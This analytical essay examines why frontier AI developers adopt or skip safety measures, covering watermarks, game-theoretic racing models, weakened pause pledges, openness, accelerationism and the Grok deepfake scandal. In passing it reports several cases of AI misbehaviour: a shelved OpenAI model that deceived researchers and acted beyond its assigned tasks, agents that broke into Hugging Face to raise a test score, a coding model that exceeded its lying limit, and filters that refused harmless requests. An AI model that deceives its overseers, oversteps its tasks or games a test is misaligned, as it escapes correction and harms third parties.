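The Future of Life Institute described OpenAI's watermark as unreleased because the institute's evidence ended in June 2026. OpenAI put watermarks in images in May and in audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). From 2 August, the EU AI Act required companies to mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect. OpenAI announced a text watermark in response to the law on 5 October, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026).

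*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would add the watermark to eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models could turn it on for some of those models, but it would not be a worldwide default. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

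OpenAI adopted a watermark that people can still defeat by editing, though this weakness had been one of its main objections to watermarking in 2024. The objection may have been sincere, but it was not enough to stop OpenAI once the law required marking. The law penalized leaving the watermark out, which raised E in the earlier inequality. Because it also applied to rivals, it made it harder for users to escape watermarks by switching, which lowered r. We can't tell from OpenAI's decision which change mattered more. Competition may also help explain why OpenAI left the watermark off by default outside the EU. Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it to one region.

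The detector can still lead to false accusations. OpenAI's figures assume a target false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays written by students themselves would wrongly flag about 100. OpenAI limits this danger by giving the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, but this means most teachers and readers cannot use it.

### A delay that OpenAI accepted

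A week before it announced the watermark, OpenAI had made a much more obvious sacrifice for safety. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to Gangwar, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

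OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product, so it does not always put avoiding delay ahead of safety. But the sacrifice was smaller than it first seemed. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, only about a month after the planned release of the model it replaced. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because paying customers do not want an agent that deceives them or opens their apps without permission, and much of the harm from those faults would have fallen on OpenAI itself. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that fell mainly on third parties.

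### Cheap measures left unused

High cost cannot explain why a company lacks a whistleblower policy. If three people, each costing $400,000 a year, spent three months writing one, the total would be $300,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies, so other companies could copy much of the work. Mistral and DeepSeek have not published one, and the main reason must be something other than cost, such as disbelief, poor organisation or a wish to avoid scrutiny.

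One reply is that small costs add up. If each of the 40 measures on Shlegeris's list took as much work as that policy, the list would take 30 people a year and cost $12 million. A company with thousands of employees could easily manage this, but one with 100 would need almost a third of its staff. Skilled people and senior managers' attention are also harder to find than money, as Anthropic's transfers before the launch of Fable 5 suggest.

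A shortage of staff might explain why a small company adopts only some of the 40 measures. It does not explain why the company would omit those that require the least work, which it should adopt first unless it thinks they do very little good. It is also a poor defence for large companies. Alibaba, one of the largest companies in China, has no published safety framework, while the much smaller Anthropic has had one since 2023.

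Following a framework, though, may cost much more than writing one. If the framework includes a commitment to pause, the company may one day have to delay its most valuable product, and California law can now hold large developers to what they publish. A company might reasonably hesitate to make that commitment. But it could start with a framework that covered only testing and reporting, so fear of a future pause would not explain why it published no framework at all.

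A whistleblower policy carries no comparable risk of delay. It does help employees reveal embarrassing facts, and a company that expected many such reports might find the policy damaging, which would give outsiders more reason to want it.

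## Competition between developers

A developer suffers a competitive loss when a safety measure drives customers, investors or staff to a rival without it. If every developer adopts the measure, each still bears its direct cost but avoids the competitive loss, because nobody can switch to a rival that lacks it. In the earlier example, a filter would have brought a developer a net gain of $30 million if every rival had one too, but the developer lost $40 million of business to rivals without filters, leaving it with a net loss of $10 million.

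That example left out the business a developer could win by going without a filter while its rivals had one. The size of this gain determines whether developers can solve the problem by reassuring one another or need someone to enforce an agreement.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two identical developers, A and B, each decide whether to install the filter. If A installs it alone, A loses $10 million overall, and B gains the $40 million of business that A gives up. Each cell below shows A's result and then B's, in millions of dollars, compared with neither having a filter.

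| | B installs the filter | B goes without |
|---|---|---|
| A installs the filter | 30, 30 | −10, 40 |
| A goes without | 40, −10 | 0, 0 |

If B installs the filter, A makes $40 million by going without it and $30 million by installing it. If B goes without, A breaks even by doing the same and loses $10 million by installing it. Either way, A is $10 million better off without the filter. The same is true of B, so neither installs it, and each misses the $30 million it would have made if both had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each developer would gain $10 million by breaking its promise. An enforceable fine of more than $10 million for going without the filter would solve it.

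Now suppose B would keep only $10 million of what A lost, because it would have to offer discounts and rent more computing power to take on A's customers.

| | B installs the filter | B goes without |
|---|---|---|
| A installs the filter | 30, 30 | −10, 10 |
| A goes without | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

A's best choice now depends on what B does. If B installs the filter, A prefers $30 million to $10 million and installs it too. If B doesn't, A still prefers breaking even to losing $10 million, so it doesn't install it either. This is an assurance game, in which each developer will adopt the measure if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, A should install the filter if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will. An inspector whom both developers trust might be enough, and no fine is necessary.

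### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a much larger prize, the first transformative AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

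A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows any team's ability, including its own. If they all choose safety level s, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ measures how much ability matters relative to safety. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, where e measures the enmity between teams, so its expected gain is seε/μ. The team has a 1 in n chance of winning,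 so the extra risk of disaster reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The other two cases are teams that know only their own ability and teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team's ability known | Each knows its own | All abilities known |
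|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both make a disaster more likely. The danger falls as μ, the importance of ability relative to cutting corners, rises. For two fully hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's ability, doubling μ removes the danger altogether. Extra teams can reduce the danger if μ is high and each team knows only its own ability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that took few risks.

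The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead. Developers in an assurance game, however, need information about each other's precautions. Publishing benchmark scores could therefore intensify the race, while independent safety inspections would calm it.

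The model has only one prize and one decision, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can win back lost customers. Its teams also cannot make agreements with each other. It still shows that competition can reduce safety even when developers would bear all the harm from any disaster they cause, as every team in the model would.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful about agreements in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that developers are more likely to cooperate if they:

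- trust one another to do so
- gain a lot from mutual restraint
- lose little by showing restraint alone
- gain little by exploiting a rival's restraint
- would all suffer if nobody held back

Apart from trust, these factors are the payoffs in the tables above, and companies and governments can change them. A drop from $40 million to $10 million in the gain from exploiting a careful rival was enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

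### The retreat from pause commitments

The main evidence that competition affects real decisions is that leading developers have weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

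Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but concedes that this had not yet happened. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

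The new policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
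| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise to match careful competitors suits an assurance game, but Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In the example above, a developer needed only to think its rival was more than one-third likely to act. The promise about better safeguards covers many known safety measures, because it applies to safeguards a rival already uses. Anthropic does not promise to delay for these either, even when they would burden it no more than they burden the rival.

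Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case to other companies and governments. Governments had also acted slowly, and some planned protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic said that it had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and "at reasonable costs". By its own account, then, competition had not made those safeguards unaffordable, and it worried mainly about stricter ones it might need later.

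People also disagree about how firm the original promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving a personal view of the change, points out that the old policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. Outsiders who relied on those assurances had good reason to feel misled, even if the written policy contained the warning.

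OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a similar exception. According to The Rundown AI (2026), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. This makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on the least careful frontier developer. If several developers have such a clause, one careless release could allow all of them to weaken their safeguards.

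The evidence about motives is thinner for Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute tells Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pause commitments and lists Meta among the four companies that weakened or cancelled theirs. But it reports conditions about competitors for only some of the four. Competitive pressure could explain the changes at Google DeepMind and Meta, but so could a lower estimate of the danger or a wish to avoid legal obligations.

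### Offers to pause together

In the summer of 2026, the same companies began saying they might slow down if others did. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause the most advanced AI work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Its condition was that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" would have to agree, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

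Four days later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's plan. It proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*). Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each of these offers depended on other companies stopping at the same time, under terms that everyone could verify. The proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

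Developers could settle at least some of these terms. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had already proposed a scheme in which failed tests for dangerous capabilities would trigger a pause. Getting competitors to agree is harder, partly because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that these kinds would need government support.

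In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown, and said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The number of signatories suggests that the pressure is more than an excuse made up by executives, though employees also benefit when their company stays ahead.

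A developer's offer to stop if others stop does not reveal whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. The offer would be sincere in an assurance game, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could make it too, hoping to break the agreement and take its rivals' customers once they stopped. Accepting inspection is better evidence of sincerity, since a developer that planned to cheat would want to avoid it. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, whether or not its rivals did the same. By the end of November, the company had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture in place, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

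### If a careful company stops alone

Suppose a careful company has a 5% chance of causing a disaster with the next generation of AI, while its closest rival has a 20% chance. If the careful company stops and the rival takes the lead, the danger rises from 5% to 20%. The careful company also loses revenue that funds safety research, access to the most advanced models for study, and influence over governments and other developers. It could therefore refuse to pause even if it cared nothing about profit. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in *What's Happening Now*).

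The prospect of a less careful rival taking the lead is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but it depends on the rival being close behind and much less careful. A company with a six-month lead could stop for six weeks and still be ahead. Each leading company can also regard itself as the careful one. The AI Safety Index scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close together to give much confidence that the world would be far safer with a particular one of them in front, although xAI and DeepSeek scored much lower.

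OpenAI and Anthropic have both since paused some of their work without waiting for rivals. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold in late August, according to The Rundown AI.

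Anthropic delayed training its next model without a particular incident forcing it to. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to ruin the company. But the rise is only weak evidence that they welcomed the delay, because there were also rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

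The same announcement gives a rough idea of how much competition limits Anthropic's caution. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. It may be starting with a short trial for practical reasons, but the difference is what one would expect if the company wanted to wait longer and thought it would fall too far behind by doing so alone.

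### What the race cannot explain

Competition is a poor explanation for why developers leave out safety measures that would give rivals no advantage. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would lose hardly any customers by setting up a clear whistleblowing channel. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives. Google DeepMind could publish this information without delaying any releases.

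Companies also help create the pressure they describe. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". He thinks this is worth it because a leading company can pull others towards better practices, which he calls a race to the top. For example, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

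If he is right, some safety measures give a company a competitive advantage by attracting staff. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which lends this some support. However, a company that can lead others to raise their safety standards can presumably also lead them to lower them, and Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment may have made similar retreats easier to defend. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers that a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

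The leading company could in principle reduce competitive pressure without leaving the market. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by AI researcher Jeremy Howard that the company with the best model should let everyone else use it but not use it for its own frontier research. Howard argues that the frontier would then stop advancing. But a rival could use that model to build a better one, so the plan works only if each new leader accepts the same restriction. Howard does not want to slow AI development, but he argues that a leader that says it wants to could show more restraint than Anthropic has.

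If only competition keeps a company from adopting safety measures, it should welcome a law that binds every developer. Amodei has proposed such a law, but some developers have lobbied against rules that would apply to everyone. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. A company may reasonably oppose a particular bill because it is badly written or would leave foreign competitors free to get ahead. If it opposes every workable version, it must have a reason other than competition for avoiding the measures.

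## Openness, acceleration and opposition to censorship

A developer can also reject a safety measure on principle. It may accept that the danger is real and the measure affordable, but still think it wrong to keep models closed, to slow down useful technology or to decide for adults what they may read. In the earlier inequality, this objection is represented by v, the value a developer places on not restricting its model. Each of these three commitments has influential supporters in the AI industry, but rules out only some of the known safety measures.

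| Commitment | Central claim | Rules out | Gives no reason to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone should be able to download and study a model | Safeguards that need the developer's continuing control, such as bans | Data filtering, tests before release, incident reporting |
| Accelerationism | Delay costs lives and wealth | Pauses, slow tests, most compulsory rules | Cheap filters, weight security |
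| Opposition to censorship | Safeguards impose the developer's opinions on users | Refusals of lawful but offensive requests | Hacking tests, whistleblower channels, filters against images of child abuse |

### Openness

In November 2024, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists who wanted to make open models safer. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, set out the results of this meeting, the Columbia Convening. Their case for openness rests on four claims:

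1. Outsiders who can examine a model can find faults that its developer missed.
2. People who run a model themselves can choose their own safety tools, and no unexpected update will break them.
3. Communities with different languages and cultures can set their own standards, so a few companies do not set them for everyone.
4. Attackers often get hold of dangerous tools anyway, so withholding the tools mainly hurts defenders.

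For the first claim, they give the example of standard accuracy measures that need a model's probability scores, which closed services such as GPT-4 did not supply. They take the last claim from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which said that specialists generally hold this view of open-source security tools.

A developer that publishes its weights cannot take them back or ban a dangerous user, which strengthens the case for testing a model before release. None of the four claims is an argument against such testing, filtering training data or protecting whistleblowers. The participants wanted more safety tools, including better ones for removing images of child abuse from training data. They complained that a lack of common standards made safeguards for open models slow and expensive to install, while most closed services came with filters built in.

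The main weakness of this case is that François and colleagues' convening set aside determined, experienced attackers, the situation in which open weights are most dangerous, and concentrated on accidents and misuse by people with little skill. Their finding that openness can improve safety therefore does not show whether a developer should publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Security tools are also a poor comparison here, because defenders can often repair software within days but cannot protect a population from a new virus that quickly.

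François and colleagues reply that the debate has focused on malicious people and neglected careless deployment and casual abuse, which cause many of today's most pressing problems. Their fourth claim is also persuasive when a new model is no more capable than those already available for download, because one more release adds little danger. It is much less persuasive for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability. A developer has to test its model to know which case applies.

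### Accelerationism

The best-known defence of developing technology faster is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argues that everything good comes from economic growth, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He expects AI to prevent deaths from causes like disease and car crashes. He therefore argues that slowing AI down would let people die, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". He also claims that there has been a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, and lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among its names.

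Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. This challenges the earlier argument that developers are too careless because most of the harm falls on other people. The developer in that example ignored 97% of the damage from an accident. If it also ignores 98% of the benefits of its technology, the two errors could roughly cancel out when it decides whether to release a model. They do not cancel out when it decides whether to add a good filter, because the filter leaves nearly all the benefits intact and there is little to weigh against the harm it would prevent.

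The claim that people will die if AI is delayed is not enough to rule out a delay either. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a six-week delay would lead to about 115,000 deaths. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people, about 70,000 times as many. The delay would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 70,000. To reject the delay, an accelerationist has to believe that extinction is almost impossible or that waiting would not make it less likely. Someone who shared Andreessen's values but accepted the 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers could easily support the delay.

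Fortune (2023) raised a simpler version of this objection by asking about the lives that AI might end. Andreessen answers that the precautionary principle, which calls for caution about possible harms, would have prevented nearly all progress. He blames it for holding back nuclear power, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He is right that excessive caution can harm people, and a rule requiring proof of safety could stop almost anything. However, most known safety measures do not require such proof, and a company can protect its weights or report an incident without stopping work.

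Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that reaches a similar conclusion from physics and evolution. Its founding ideas appear in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in the newsletter of the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, whom Andreessen names among his "patron saints". The notes claim that the universe favours forms of life that capture more energy, and that intelligence helps them do so, but express no particular loyalty to biological life. They treat markets as a kind of intelligence too, because markets direct resources to whatever proves useful. They also argue that populations adapt faster when their members vary more, whereas regulators suppress variation and rely on simple models of a system too chaotic to control. They conclude that society should let people experiment freely.

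This is an argument against mandatory pauses and uniform rules, but not against safeguards a company chooses for itself. A varied market would presumably include some very cautious companies.

Critics object that a natural tendency is not good just because it is natural. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants to recycle her nutrients. A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says supporters respond that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that the tendency is good. If nobody could slow AI down, supporters would also have no need to campaign against people who try.

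A better defence relies on markets. A contributor to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, on the forum LessWrong, thinks people mainly disagree over whether markets alone will keep AI in line with human interests. Markets do punish faults that customers notice, and companies learn from their failures. But nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, and, as Trout argued, preventing rare catastrophes does not reliably pay.

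### Opposition to censorship

Andreessen also counts "speech control and thought control" among his enemies. Elon Musk, who controls xAI and the social network X, wrote in April 2022 that he defined free speech as whatever the law allows and opposed censorship that went far beyond it. Applied to AI, the argument is that every filter reflects somebody's judgement about what is harmful, and that a few employees make that judgement for millions of adults, who never chose them and could decide for themselves. On this view, the law should be the only limit on what a model will produce.

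The worry is reasonable. Filters do refuse harmless requests, as customers of Claude Fable 5 found, and a company can use its control over a model to protect itself. For example, Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that in February 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and that xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee. The incident supports the fear of hidden censorship, though Musk, who owns xAI, says he opposes censorship.

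Many safeguards, however, protect people other than the user. A filter that stops a stranger from turning a woman's photograph into pornography protects someone who has not consented, and it does not dictate what the stranger may think. An opponent of censorship can reply that the law should punish people who misuse a tool rather than restrict the tool, as it does with photo-editing software. This works only if the police can find the culprits, and it works less well when the tool needs no skill and produces images by the million.

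### Grok and the sexual images

xAI designed Grok to be permissive. Its image and video generator had a "spicy" mode, and its instructions reportedly allowed a great deal. Lawyers for Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing xAI over sexualised fakes of herself, say the developers told Grok not to help with crimes. But they say the instructions set no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, adds that the lawyers call this a deliberate choice.

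In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. X first put the responsibility on users. In early January, its safety account warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 12 January, the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

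Within days, X said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this was illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported. Ofcom called X's actions a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

Regulators and critics quickly got xAI to change its stated policy, but the product changed much less. In February, Reuters found that Grok still made such images, even when journalists warned it that the people shown had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that another investigation had found explicit fakes still on the platform. Ofcom's investigation was still open when the regulator updated its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*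 (2026) in October.

The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by December either, and a penalty changes a developer's decision only if the developer expects to pay it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services, but none of its three annual reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the week she wrote, and she questions whether Europe needs new rules more than enforcement of existing ones.

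Someone who thinks the law is the proper limit on speech would be expected to ban undressing people in images only where the law forbids it, but so would a company that wants to avoid fines. The images of children are harder to explain by principle, because there was little doubt that they were illegal, and Musk's own definition of free speech would not protect them.

A lack of staff may explain more. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. But xAI also chose the team's size, and it could have restricted the image tool until it had enough people to supervise it.

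Others suspect a financial motive. A class action filed in January alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to "capitalize" on the demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Vergnolle also cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Both claims are unproven.

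### What former xAI staff say

The most direct evidence about Musk's motives comes from people who left xAI. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks in February 2026. Half of its twelve founders had then left. One of the two, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety, and he publicly thanked Musk when he left.

Two former employees then spoke anonymously to The Verge, as Tangermann reports in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*. One described safety as a "dead org at xAI". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was deliberately pushing for a less restrained model because he more or less equates safety with censorship.

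If the second employee is right, ideology was a direct cause of xAI's missing safeguards. But this is one unnamed person's interpretation of Musk's views. Both former employees also complained that xAI was stuck copying its rivals. A company that cannot build a better chatbot than its rivals may loosen restrictions to stand out, whatever its owner believes about censorship.

Musk instead attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. This does not answer the complaint about safety, and it is compatible with what the former employees said, since a company in a hurry could neglect safety without objecting to it in principle.

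*Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, by the employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, summarises the lawsuit Devin Kim filed in California on 9 June 2026. Kim joined xAI in 2024 to work on post-training, the stage that shapes how a trained model behaves, and later led work on research tools. He says he repeatedly warned managers that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders. The court has to decide whether xAI fired him because of his warnings or for a legitimate reason, such as poor performance.

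Kim's allegations are unproven. If true, they would show that xAI's managers knew about weak safeguards before the image scandal, but not that ideology was the reason they ignored him. An opponent of censorship might dismiss complaints about discrimination and misinformation as matters of opinion, but could hardly dismiss a complaint about instructions for weapons of mass destruction in the same way.

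Opposition to censorship also cannot explain xAI's lack of a whistleblowing policy, or its release of a coding model that had exceeded the company's own limit on lying.

### Openness when it stops paying

One way to tell whether a developer holds a principle out of conviction or self-interest is to see what it does when the principle starts to cost it money. Meta used to be the leading American advocate of open weights. In a July 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would spread power and be safer because many people could examine them. He also gave business reasons. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little revenue, and an open standard would save it from depending on a competitor's platform.

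Meta's commitment to openness depended on circumstances, and Zuckerberg's position later changed. In July 2025, as Meta was building a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026, Meta launched the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, and kept the weights private. Zuckerberg's stated concern was safety, but Meta had spent heavily to catch up and also had a commercial reason not to give the model to its rivals.

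Meta's safety practice seems to have improved somewhat over the same period. Its grade in the AI Safety Index rose and its safety framework became more detailed, although Meta also weakened its pledge to pause. Keeping the weights private makes filters and bans more effective, so Meta has one less excuse for not using them. But openness had not prevented it from publishing a better framework earlier.

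Developers that trail the leaders have a commercial reason to publish weights. Few customers will pay for the fourth-best chatbot, but many businesses will try a free model they can run and modify themselves. François and colleagues cite a 2024 study by a16z in which 46% of leaders at Fortune 500 companies said they strongly preferred open-source models. The firm invests in AI companies, so it is not neutral, but the demand it reports is plausible.

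The other material these developers publish gives a better idea of their motives. A developer that released weights so that outsiders could check its work should also want them to see its safety tests. DeepSeek and Mistral publish weights, but neither had reported hacking tests for the model that the AI Safety Index reviewed. Outside scrutiny therefore does not seem to be their main reason for openness, unless they lack the staff to do more. They might still sincerely want to spread power, which requires only the weights. As long as openness also wins them users, their behaviour cannot show which motive matters more. It would show more if one of them built the best model in the world and had to decide whether to release the weights.

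### Leading the Future

Accelerationism also affects developers that do not share it, because its supporters spend money to influence the law. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from a16z, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It promised in its launch statement to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China take the lead in AI (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

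In the inequality, a successful campaign against regulation keeps E low because developers face fewer penalties for leaving measures out. It also keeps r high because no law forces a careful company's rivals to adopt the same measures. Even a developer that would like to be safer may then decide against adopting them.

The donors' beliefs and interests are hard to separate. Andreessen had published his manifesto two years earlier, so he did not invent his views for the campaign, but he also stands to profit as an investor if AI companies grow quickly. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that all of the super PAC's $25 million in new money in the first quarter of 2026 came from a16z and its two founders. Brockman's case is more awkward because he helped fund a campaign for lighter rules while OpenAI, where he is president, was publicly calling for international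 coordination on AI safety. He withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, which suggests that staff can influence leaders' actions as well as their statements.

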